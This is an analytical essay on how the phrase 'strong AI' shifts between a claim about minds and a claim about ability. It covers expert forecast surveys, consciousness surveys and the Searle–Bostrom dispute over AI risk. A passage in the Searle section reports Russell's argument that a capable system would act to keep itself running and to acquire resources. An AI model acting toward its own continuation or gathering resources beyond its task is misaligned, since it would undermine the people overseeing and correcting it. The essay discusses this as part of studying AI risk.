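The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wanted a question they could put to people with very different views of AI. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they explain that existing terms, such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", would have linked their questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. They also wanted a definition based on what a machine can do, without relying on the idea of a general "human level". So they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

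The term "strong AI" would have met none of these criteria. Philosophers associated it with Searle and futurists with Kurzweil, and only one of its two senses was about ability.

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist. Respondents could also answer "never". The 170 replies, collected in 2012 and 2013, gave median years of 2022, 2040 and 2075. Seven respondents, or about 4%, answered "never" for the 50% chance, compared with 41% at AI@50. The samples and the form of the questions differed too much to attribute the whole drop to the clearer definition, but defining HLMI in terms of jobs gave people who doubted machine consciousness much less reason to say "never".

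The replies came from four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (43), people from two AGI conferences (72), members of the Greek AI association (26), and 29 of the 100 most cited authors in AI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only those 29 were leading experts, and that the AGI researchers, who were the keenest to reply, might be predisposed to expect HLMI early. The worry is reasonable, but the two groups' median dates for an even chance of HLMI were only ten years apart, at 2040 for the AGI group and 2050 for the most cited authors.

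Respondents still thought about minds even when given a careful definition. In the free comments that Müller published as PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one expert doubts that any machine based on digital technology will combine many different human abilities, as people do when they move between professions. He expects more from biological computers, which might be better able to "act, think and behave" like us. His doubt is about ability and so belongs in a survey of HLMI, but his preference for biological computers sounds more like Searle's view that a thinking machine would need to be made of the right kind of material. He may have assumed that acting and thinking come together, in which case the year he gave would be a forecast of both.

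### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts has since run the largest series of these surveys, led by Katja Grace. It kept the name HLMI but set a much higher standard. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. In that survey, HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that matched a typical worker in three-quarters of all professions, at twice the cost, would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but fall far short of this one.

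Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an even chance of HLMI by 2040, while respondents to the first AI Impacts survey gave 2061. The dates probably differ because the second survey's definition of HLMI was harder to meet. A reader who saw only the abbreviation could mistake the gap for experts becoming two decades more pessimistic in three or four years, at a time when AI was improving quickly.

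AI Impacts also asked some of the respondents, chosen at random, when there would be "full automation of labour", meaning that for any occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. Their answers were decades apart from the answers about HLMI, although the two sound nearly the same. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found such a gap again in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers asked about tasks gave an even chance by 2047, and those asked about occupations gave an even chance by 2116.

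Both questions are about what machines can do, and a machine that understood nothing could satisfy either, so that gap of 69 years does not measure the difference between ability and mind. The question about occupations excluded any part of a job where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. The word "occupation" may still have made some respondents think of nurses or judges, and of whether a machine could really care or judge, but the answers don't show which respondents, if any, did.

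Grace and her colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, machines that do every task better than people could also do every occupation, so full automation should not come later than HLMI. In that case the gap comes from how respondents react to the wording. But the relation between tasks and occupations is open to dispute, and the questions differ in other ways. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science will continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents consider several occupations one at a time, which may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not.

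In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether the respondents really expect people to have AI that does everything better and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the gap between the two dates should not include the decades that employers and governments might take to use what already works. Respondents may have ignored this instruction. If they followed it, they gave two very different dates for what looks like one state of technology.

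A smaller change in the questions also affected the forecast dates. Some respondents estimated the probability that the event would happen by a given year, while others estimated the year by which its probability would reach a given level. The first group gave later forecasts for the same event.

A later date sometimes simply reflects a more demanding standard. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks machines could feasibly automate. The median answer was about a fifth at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median respondent gave an even chance of reaching 90% in 25 years, but of reaching 99% only in 50 years. Respondents evidently expected the last few tasks to be very hard to automate, so the forecast was 25 years later when the standard was "all" tasks rather than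 "nearly all".

Experts can disagree even when the question is precise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would by 2040 solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. Because the milestone is so clear, the disagreement was almost entirely about the future of AI rather than the meaning of the question.

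### The survey published in 2026

AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the year by which respondents saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved to 2042, and the year for full automation of labour to 2098. The table gives the even-chance years from each round.

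| Year of survey | HLMI (every task) | Full automation of labour (every occupation) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Portfolio gives 2059 as the 2022 forecast for HLMI, a year earlier than Grace and her colleagues do. The forecast dates for both wordings have moved nearer since 2022, and the gap between them has narrowed. The choice of wording still makes a bigger difference than eight years of progress in AI, over which the HLMI date moved by 19 years between the first survey and the latest.

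The newest figures come from answers researchers gave in December 2024, 21 months before publication. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, using 19,874 email addresses. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed those invited by mistake. AI Impacts warns that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at such venues than they used to.

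A more recent poll used a much less demanding definition and got much earlier dates. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that does a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought it already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and only 3.9% thought it impossible. These researchers might well have given a later date for machines that do *every* task better and more cheaply. They had also seen almost two more years of AI than the people in the AI Impacts survey, and the poll can't show how much of the difference is due to the definition and how much to the extra time.

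The review of AGI forecasting calls 2047 the "median estimate" of the 2023 AI Impacts respondents, as do many others. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers, showing how likely that person thought HLMI was by any given year. It then averaged the curves and found the year at which the average reached 50%, rather than taking the median of individual years. This is a sensible way to combine forecasts, but 2047 need not be a year that any particular researcher had in mind.

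### Surveys that ask about minds

A few surveys included a separate question about minds. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers used Searle's own example, asking philosophers whether the Chinese Room understands. About 67% answered or leaned towards no, and about 18% answered or leaned towards yes.

The example already assumes perfect Chinese, so advances in AI should not change those answers. A philosopher who says that the room doesn't understand can consistently accept 2042, or even next year, as the date for HLMI. The 67% is therefore not evidence that philosophers are sceptical about what AI will be able to do.

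Nor did the majority deny that machines could have minds. In the same survey, about 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, against about 3% for current ones. Searle himself could have accepted the first of these, provided that the future systems had the causal powers of a brain. (These percentages are shares of philosophers. They aren't probabilities, as the figures from the AI surveys are, so 39% does not mean that philosophers saw a 39% chance of conscious machines.)

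In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 838 members of the American public how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The median researcher gave a 1% chance by 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. The median chance given that such systems would never exist was 10% among the researchers and 25% among the public.

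These researchers came from much the same population as the ones in the AI Impacts surveys. Their estimated chance of AI having subjective experience passes 50% between 2034 and 2100, a range that includes both AI Impacts dates, 2042 for machines better at every task and 2098 for machines better at every occupation. The figures are therefore compatible with AI researchers expecting subjective experience before human-level ability, after it or at the same time. To find out which they expect, someone would have to ask the same people for both dates and for the chance of getting one without the other. A functionalist and a follower of Searle might give the same date for HLMI but disagree about whether it would have experiences.

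*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, reported somewhat earlier dates from a more specialised group. The 67 experts came from fields including AI, philosophy, forecasting and the study of digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050. People who study digital minds probably take the idea more seriously than most, much as people at AGI conferences expect AGI sooner. I would therefore give more weight to the larger survey as a measure of what AI researchers in general believe.

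Neither of these 2025 surveys tests Searle's thesis directly. He was writing about understanding, and a system might have some dim experience without understanding anything. Someone could also expect conscious computers because of their hardware, without believing that the right program is enough.

### Turning a forecast into a headline

Journalists have often reported accurately what the researchers were asked. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the probability and the standard in its headline, and omits only the requirement that machines be cheaper. But the article leaves out the much later date that other respondents gave for occupations. Knowing that date might have made readers trust the earlier one less.

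The survey's most quoted result, about disaster, also needs careful reporting. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a mean chance of 18%, and a median of 10%, that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The estimate covers both outcomes, as Portfolio warned its readers, so it would be false to report that researchers see an 18% chance that AI will kill everyone.

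A claim about ability can become a claim about mind through a few edits that each seem harmless. Suppose a hurried editor turns the 2023 survey's result into the headline "Thinking machines by 2047, say AI experts". "Machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" is too long, so the editor shortens it to "human-level AI". Many readers won't know that term, so the editor changes it to "thinking machines", assuming that a machine as good as a person at every intellectual task must think. The editor also leaves out the 50% chance because there is no room for it.

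The second step is reasonable in everyday English, where people say that a chess program is thinking about its move and mean only that it is working something out. But the headline also suggests to many readers that the machines will have minds, and the researchers gave no opinion about that. Their answers would equally support a headline saying that AI experts expect mindless machines by 2047. Kurzweil would have defended the original headline on the grounds that a machine can't perform so well without understanding. He would have to argue for that, though, because counting researchers who answered a question about tasks can't settle it.

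An accurate headline is only a little longer: "AI experts see even chance of machines beating workers at every task by 2047". An editor who wants a story about minds could use the survey by Dreksler and her colleagues, in which the median AI researcher gave a 25% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034.

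## Arguments about AI risk that change the meaning midway

Equivocation is the mistake of changing a word's meaning partway through an argument. For example, "Feathers are light, and what is light cannot be dark, so no feather is dark" seems to work only because "light" first means "not heavy" and then means "pale." Writers can make the same mistake with "strong AI" in two directions. They can start from the claim that machines lack minds and predict that machines will never be as capable as people, or start from the claim that machines are as capable as people and conclude that machines have minds.

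### From no understanding to no human-level machines

The first argument runs:

1. Running a program is never enough for understanding.
2. So strong AI is impossible.
3. Strong AI is a machine with human-level ability. *(The meaning changes here.)*
4. So machines will never reach human-level ability.

Step 1 is the conclusion of the Chinese Room argument. Searle later derived it from three axioms, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists: programs are formal, minds have mental contents, and formal structure alone is not enough for mental contents. None of these axioms is about how well a program performs, so they can't support a conclusion about performance. Step 2 follows from step 1 if "strong AI" is meant in the mind sense, though Searle would have said "false" rather than "impossible", since he was rejecting a thesis. Step 3 is roughly Kurzweil's definition. Step 4 follows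 only if "strong AI" in step 2 means a machine with human-level ability, but step 1 gives no reason to think such a machine is impossible.

J. Mark Bishop comes close to this argument in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. He was responding to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned in December 2014 that AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and supersede people. Bishop writes that the idea of the singularity rests on "Strong AI", which he defines in a footnote much as Searle did. He then argues that computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight. He concludes that some "broader aspects of human mentality" will always be beyond AI, so a person working with an AI system will always be more powerful than the system alone.

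Bishop's version shifts the meaning of "mentality", which covers both what people experience and what they can do. If computers lack consciousness and understanding, they fail to match some aspects of human mentality, but it doesn't follow that adding a person would make them more powerful. If a Chinese speaker joined Searle in the Chinese Room, someone in the room would understand Chinese, but the answers would be no better, because they were already as good as a native speaker's.

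Bishop's argument about consciousness, "Dancing with Pixies", has the same limitation. He argues that, over a limited time, we can match the changing states of any physical object to the steps of a program running on a particular input. So if running the program produced conscious experience, a cup of tea would have that experience too. Anyone who finds this absurd should deny that running a program produces consciousness. Even if Bishop is right, we can't infer anything from his argument about what programs can do, because it applies equally to a program that always wins at chess and one that always loses.

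Bishop's third argument, though, avoids this fallacy because it is about ability. He borrows Penrose's argument, which is based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If that argument is sound, a mathematician working with a program could do things that the program alone could not. But this supports an advantage in only one kind of mathematics, which is much less than Bishop concludes.

The meaning of "strong AI" shifts in the blog Afflictor's summary of a related essay by Bishop. According to the blog, Bishop thought that Hawking and others shouldn't be so concerned about "the existential threat of Strong AI". In the summary, the phrase refers to the powerful machines that Hawking feared, but Bishop had used it for machines that think and understand because of their programs.

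### From human-level machines to minds

The second argument makes the opposite move:

1. Machines have reached human-level ability.
2. So strong AI has arrived.
3. Strong AI is a machine with a mind. *(The meaning changes here.)*
4. So machines have minds.

The argument reconstructed here combines steps that different writers take separately. The first step is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has already arrived. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four academics at its San Diego campus argued this in an invited comment in *Nature*. The next two steps, that AGI is strong AI and that strong AI is conscious, could both come from IBM's guide to AGI, which describes strong AI as "generally analogous to AGI" but also as "itself a conscious mind". IBM warns that the terms are not synonyms, but a reader who forgets the warning could conclude that if AGI is here,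 so are conscious machines.

Another IBM page, *What is strong AI?*, makes that conclusion easier to reach by listing the Turing test, which examines only behaviour, under "Tests of Strong AI".

Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine*, an account of the *Nature* comment, argues that if we wait for a machine to "feel" before we call it a general intelligence, we will ignore a powerful force that is already at work. But it also says that "Alien minds are here to stay". "Minds" there seems to mean systems with general intelligence, whether or not they feel anything, but a reader could easily take it to mean systems that do feel.

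In *Is AI the next phase of evolution?*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (2026) also argues from ability to consciousness, but he does so openly. He says that the longer and more searching the interrogation a machine passes, the more convinced we should be that it is conscious. He asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the first challenge in Turing's 1950 paper. Claude produced one in a couple of seconds, then versions in Burns's Scots, in Gaelic and in the styles of several poets. Dawkins asks what more it could possibly take to convince people that such machines are conscious.

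Dawkins's argument depends on the premise that this kind of performance is good evidence of consciousness, which Searle would have rejected. It doesn't use the phrase "strong AI" or depend on a word with two meanings. But Dawkins is wrong to credit Turing with an operational definition of a conscious being. Turing asked whether machines could think, and wrote that he didn't need to solve the mystery of consciousness to answer that question.

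### Searle's 2014 essay on superintelligence

Haggstrom writes in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay* that talk of conscious AI tends to invite the "all-too-common misunderstanding" that AI must become conscious before it can threaten humanity's existence. Some people may believe this because they confuse two meanings of a word, but Searle argued for something close to it.

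In October 2014 Searle reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in the *New York Review of Books*, under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know". Bostrom had warned that machines far more capable than people might destroy us. Searle replied that this was not a real danger. His reasoning, reconstructed from the passages that MIRI and others quote, runs:

1. The danger is that superintelligent computers will set out to destroy us because of their own beliefs, desires and motives.
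2. Nothing has real motives without consciousness.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So the danger is not real.

This conclusion follows without any word changing its meaning. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, a reply by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014), shows that Searle also considered the objection that appropriate behaviour is enough. Searle agreed that it is enough for many purposes, and that if a computer can fly aeroplanes and drive cars, it doesn't matter whether it is conscious. But he thought that if we are worried about a malicious superintelligence, its malice has to be real.

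Searle accepted that machines could kill people, and he found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they recognised. He denied only that computers could decide to do this by themselves. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine summarises Searle as holding that computers have no will and are dangerous only when people misuse them, as people can misuse fire or nuclear reactions.

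The first premise is the weak point, because Searle considered malicious machines and malicious programmers, but a machine can also do harm that nobody intended. Bishop shares Searle's doubt that a robot would try to subjugate people unless someone programmed it to, but gives a harmless example of an unintended result. In April 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, raised the price of an out-of-print book about flies to $23,698,655.93, although the programs had no motives and no seller had chosen that price.

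MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, published in January 2015, gives a more expensive example. In 2012 faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million. The software efficiently did something its programmers had not intended, without being malicious, and Bostrom worries about much more capable systems with the same fault.

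Searle argued in his essay that Deep Blue didn't literally play chess against Garry Kasparov, because it was not conscious of the game. MIRI builds on this example by asking us to imagine being trapped on a human-sized chess board where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush us. We would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, whether or not it counts as a chess player. According to MIRI, Bostrom is imagining a system like Deep Blue that could rearrange the physical world as skilfully as Deep Blue rearranges chess pieces.

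Stuart Russell, the textbook author, made a similar point in a passage that MIRI quotes. When a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, Russell says, it will often set the rest to extreme values. Suppose a machine runs a chemical plant and is told to maximise output and minimise cost. If heating a nearby river would save a little money, the machine might heat it as much as it could, because nothing in its instructions protects the fish. Russell also argued that a sufficiently capable system would try to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both would help it complete its task.

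Bostrom had also set aside the question Searle raised. MIRI notes that Bostrom called his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote, he wrote that a superintelligent machine could have true intentionality, despite Searle's view, but that this seemed irrelevant to the book's concerns. According to MIRI, Searle mentions neither passage.

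Searle's argument also fits badly with his 1980 paper, where he accepted that a robot running only a program might behave exactly like a person. Some people plan and commit murders, and a robot that behaved exactly like one of them would be just as dangerous, even if Searle was right to call it a mindless dummy.

Hibbard says Searle has it backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. That is a good reply to the passage about malice, but Hibbard also applies it to Searle's remark that if the inner processes are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Searle was writing there about building an artificial brain that does what real brains do. The behaviour might well be irrelevant to whether such a project had succeeded, even if it were deadly.

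MIRI did think that ambiguous words had contributed to the disagreement, and called it unfortunate that people use "AI" both for systems with mental content and subjective experience and for general-purpose systems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, the other target of the post, mixed the two senses when he wrote that with spectacular luck we would have AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years, using Searle's technical term as if it measured ability. But clearer terms would not have settled the dispute with Searle, who knew he was writing about consciousness and thought consciousness mattered to the danger.

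### Chalmers's behavioural definition

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, had already explained how to state the argument for an intelligence explosion without claiming anything about minds. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" for anything more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument has three premises:

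1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. A nuclear war or a decision to ban the research could be a defeater.

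To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that we will one day be able to emulate it closely enough to roughly reproduce human behaviour, and that the emulation would be AI. Searle and Block would challenge the last step, on the grounds that the emulation might not have a mind or be intelligent. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he avoids the dispute by stipulating that intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs. An emulation that reproduces human behaviour is then intelligent by definition. He argues that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were "truly conscious or intelligent".

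This stipulation doesn't answer Penrose or the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, because they doubted that a program could reproduce what people do. Chalmers answers them separately by arguing that the singularity doesn't require AI to be a conventional computer program. If the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, as Penrose thinks, engineers might build machines that use such processes too. Bishop combined both kinds of objection, so a response to him needs both answers.

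We can define motives by behaviour in the same way. In *Searle vs Bostrom crucial considerations for EA AI work*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor largely agrees with Chalmers. He argues that Searle's comparison between a person and a spell-checking program does not rule out computers having "motivation" in the sense Bostrom needs. A machine would have a motive in that sense if it reliably steered towards some outcome and found ways round obstacles.

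Chalmers's stipulation limits his conclusion to outputs, so it leaves open whether superintelligent machines would experience anything. He has to return to that question later in the paper, when he asks whether a person uploaded to a computer would still be conscious.

### Whether human-level ability requires understanding

Some people think a machine could not have the full range of human abilities unless it really understood things. If they are right, neither of the two invalid arguments needs an ambiguous term. The first becomes the argument that programs cannot understand and full human ability requires understanding, so no program will have full human ability. The second becomes the argument that machines have full human ability, which requires understanding, so machines understand. Kurzweil reasoned in the second way when he told Searle that only something that understood Chinese could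 convince a competent questioner.

Both new arguments are valid, but they cannot both be sound. If ability requires understanding and programs cannot understand, people must do something that programs never will. Searle did not accept that ability requires understanding, but anyone who does should treat the progress of AI as evidence about his thesis that programs cannot understand.

MIRI, though critical of Searle, concedes that a machine might need something like human consciousness to plan and to model other minds as well as we do, since nobody knows what problem consciousness evolved to solve. Bishop also offers some behavioural evidence that current systems lack understanding, citing in a footnote a finding by Szegedy and colleagues that imperceptible changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. The Chinese Room makes no such mistakes, so this evidence supports his claim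 only if a lack of understanding shows up in performance.

Bishop also quotes a Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons, which describes a more specific way ability might depend on having a mind. In the report's example, a frightened mother runs towards her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and hold fire, but a robot might see only two armed people and a third running towards it. The philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello argue that a system without emotions cannot predict other people's emotions "based on its own states". That is true, but the system might predict them in another way. MIRI points out that we can predict what bears are likely to do without knowing whether they are conscious. Engineers could likewise test how well a robot recognises frightened parents without deciding whether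 it feels fear.

In *AI prediction case study 3*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh derive a testable prediction from a weaker version of the connection, the assumption that understanding is harder to simulate without having it. In their example, two otherwise equal teams compete to pass the Turing test. One writes ordinary computer programs, while the other builds a machine from brain-like components. If Searle's intuitions are right, only the second team's machine might really understand, so that team is more likely to win.

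Ordinary computers were the first to pass as human in conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges compared OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 with a real person in five-minute text conversations and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because companies have spent enormous sums on language models and nobody has made a comparable effort with brain-like components.

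The result also doesn't refute the stronger claim that *full* human ability requires understanding. A five-minute conversation tests only a small part of what people can do, and it falls short of the long and searching interrogation Dawkins has in mind. Most of the researchers in the Cybernews poll did not think AGI existed yet. Someone who thinks programs cannot understand can still say that the abilities programs lack are the ones that require understanding. But this becomes harder to believe as programs do more of the things that once seemed to require understanding, such as writing essays and passing difficult exams.

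"Understanding" also has two meanings. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that current models really understand, but he doesn't claim that being one feels like anything. He relies on Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness (felt experience) and access consciousness (information being available to many parts of a system at once). Masley argues that understanding sometimes depends on access consciousness, and that current models can reproduce what it requires. If he is right, then even if full ability requires understanding, it may not follow that a capable machine has experiences. Searle equated real understanding with conscious understanding, so he would say Masley had left out the essential part.

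The philosopher Tom McClelland thinks that no available evidence can settle whether AI is conscious. In SciTechDaily's *We May Never Know if AI Is Conscious, Says Cambridge Philosopher*, he says there is no evidence that the right computational structure produces consciousness, and none that consciousness is essentially biological. Test scores don't help decide between these views, because people who hold either one can accept the same scores. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has likewise said that the company does not know whether its models are conscious, or even what it would mean for a model to be conscious, according to NDTV's *Could Machines Become Conscious?*.

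## The meanings in use today and how to tell them apart

Writers now use "strong AI" mainly for four things: the thesis that the right program is enough for a mind, a conscious machine, a machine with human-level ability, and superintelligence. The thesis and the conscious machine are easy to confuse because both concern minds. But someone can accept that a machine could be conscious and still reject the thesis, as Searle did.

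### Four meanings

Philosophers still use "strong AI" for the claim about minds. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) defends Searle's critique of that claim and connects the critique with what Alexander Lerchner calls the "abstraction fallacy", the mistake of treating a computational description of a physical system as the physical process itself. The paper's main opponents are philosophers who say that computation is a real property of physical mechanisms, such as circuits of neurons. Bishop and Nasuto answer that somebody still has to choose which physical states count as steps of the computation, because the physical facts alone don't settle it. Although they reject strong AI and think consciousness depends on how a living body organises and maintains itself, they leave open whether people could build a conscious machine on the same principles.

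In their January 2025 survey, *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, Alhassan and Fuseini Mumuni use "strong AI" as a name for a conscious machine and call AGI fundamentally different. But they also say that AGI includes "a degree of self-awareness", and that general intelligence needs "embodied sentience", which they define as the ability to have subjective experiences and feel sensations. If so, an AGI would also have to be conscious, and consciousness would not distinguish strong AI from AGI.

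In *The Language Labyrinth*, a chapter on AI terminology, Rehak (2021) treats "strong AI" and "AGI" as two names for the same thing. Like the Mumunis, he expects strong AI to be conscious, but they disagree about whether "AGI" also implies consciousness. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) also equates the terms, and adds creativity and motivation to the traits such a system would have.

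The philosopher Christian List uses "strong AI" to describe ability. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he defines it as AI closer to human intelligence in its "flexibility or generality", and says that chatbots are increasingly making it a reality. He reserves "AGI" for systems that match or exceed people across many tasks, so his definition of strong AI is less demanding than Kurzweil's. *Weak vs. strong AI*, an undated page from the German university THWS, also defines strong AI by what it can do, but says it is "not yet within reach". Its definition requires a system to recognise and define tasks for itself and solve new problems. Because their definitions differ, List and THWS could agree completely about what today's chatbots can do and still disagree about whether strong AI is arriving.

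"Human-level" is also ambiguous. Pablo and Leo, who edited the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on AI, point out that it can mean matching people in each capacity that makes up human intelligence, or only matching them overall. A machine that was brilliant at mathematics but worse than people at planning could be human-level in the second sense but not the first. They add that nobody has a clear rule for weighing one capacity against another.

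The same entry is the main recent evidence that people use "strong AI" to mean superintelligence. In it, Pablo and Leo call the phrase "multiply ambiguous" and say it can mean AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, "among other things", which presumably include the mind sense. However, they are reporting this usage, not using the phrase that way themselves, and they cite only a 2021 version of Wikipedia's article. In 2015, Andrew Smart defined a strong AI as having "vastly superior memory and computational abilities" but then concluded that it would have to be conscious.

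A rarer meaning comes from the AI researcher Donald Michie, who in 1988 divided machine learning into weak, strong and ultrastrong, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. A weak system makes better predictions as it gets more data, a strong one can also explain what it has learned, and an ultrastrong one can teach it to a person. By this standard AlphaGo, the program that beat leading professionals at the board game Go, is weak AI because it can't explain its moves.

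### How papers on AGI classify strong AI

In the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues review nine attempts to define AGI or something like it. One is headed "Strong AI – Systems Possessing Consciousness" and gives Searle's 1980 definition. They allow that strong AI might be one path to AGI, but reject it as an impractical definition because scientists don't agree on how to tell whether a machine is conscious.

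Morris and colleagues define AGI by its capabilities, and they say explicitly that it need not think or understand in a human-like way, or be conscious. Searle's mindless robot could therefore qualify. Shane Legg, who suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel, is a co-author. Morris and colleagues write that Searle "mused" the definition they quote, which hides that he was describing a view he opposed. Their heading also treats "strong AI" as a kind of system, though Searle used the term for a thesis about programs.

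Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues include the same quotation in a table of definitions of "AGI and related concepts" in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They say they included accounts that avoid the term "AGI" but pursue the similar goal of human-level intelligence. Searle's definition doesn't fit that description, because it sets no level of intelligence and he wasn't proposing a goal. The table also contains Gubrud's definition, under which AGI doesn't have to be conscious, and Smart's, under which a strong AI does. This variety supports the paper's argument that researchers only seem to agree about what they are trying to build. But a reader who took every row as a definition of AGI would wrongly conclude that Searle had proposed one.

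*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) maps definitions of AGI on two axes, one of which separates systems that can learn tasks from systems that can already do them. It also considers a third axis, running from observable capability to subjective understanding, and cites Searle for it. This axis could sort definitions by what they emphasise, but it couldn't sort machines, because a machine might have both capability and understanding, as people do.

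### Whether the mind sense is returning

If "AGI" now covers ability, writers could go back to using "strong AI" only for minds. The clearest sign of this is the difference between two IBM explainers. In 2021, IBM described strong AI as "also known as" AGI. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, a newer IBM page updated in July 2026, Bergmann and Downie (2024) write that strong AI "usually refers to consciousness or a true mind". They took part of this from the DeepMind paper, reusing its heading about systems possessing consciousness almost word for word.

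Writers are also still coining new terms based on the mind sense. Aïda Elamrani's *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* distinguishes weak from strong artificial consciousness, and *Human Creativity and AI* (2025) does the same for artificial creativity. In the second paper, a machine must be truly creative to count as strong, and the paper connects this with whether the machine is aware of its own creative activity. Confusingly, both papers use the abbreviation "Strong AC".

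Philosophers never stopped using "strong AI" for a claim about minds, so their recent papers are not evidence that this meaning is returning. List's paper counts against a return, because he is a philosopher writing about agency and responsibility, and he still uses "strong AI" for ability.

"AGI" also remains connected with minds. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that people often associate AGI with consciousness and sentience. J. E. Aguilera Briones's *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement, such as performing tasks, replacing paid work or learning new skills efficiently, and none of its groups is based on consciousness. However, the paper includes only definitions precise enough to show what they measure. Scientists have no agreed measure of consciousness, so a definition based on it would have been unlikely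 to qualify.

Some writers who define AGI carefully now reserve the term "strong AI" for conscious machines. The evidence doesn't show that most writers do so, or that Searle's thesis is becoming better known outside philosophy.

To find out whether the mind sense is returning, researchers could take a random sample of texts containing "strong AI" from each year since 2000, with separate samples for academic papers and newspapers. Two readers would independently assign each use to one of the meanings or mark it as unclear. If the mind sense is returning, its share of the uses should fall and then rise again. Counting its uses would not help much, because people now write far more about AI of every kind. Researchers could also test what the phrase conveys by asking readers whether a machine described as "a strong AI" must be conscious.

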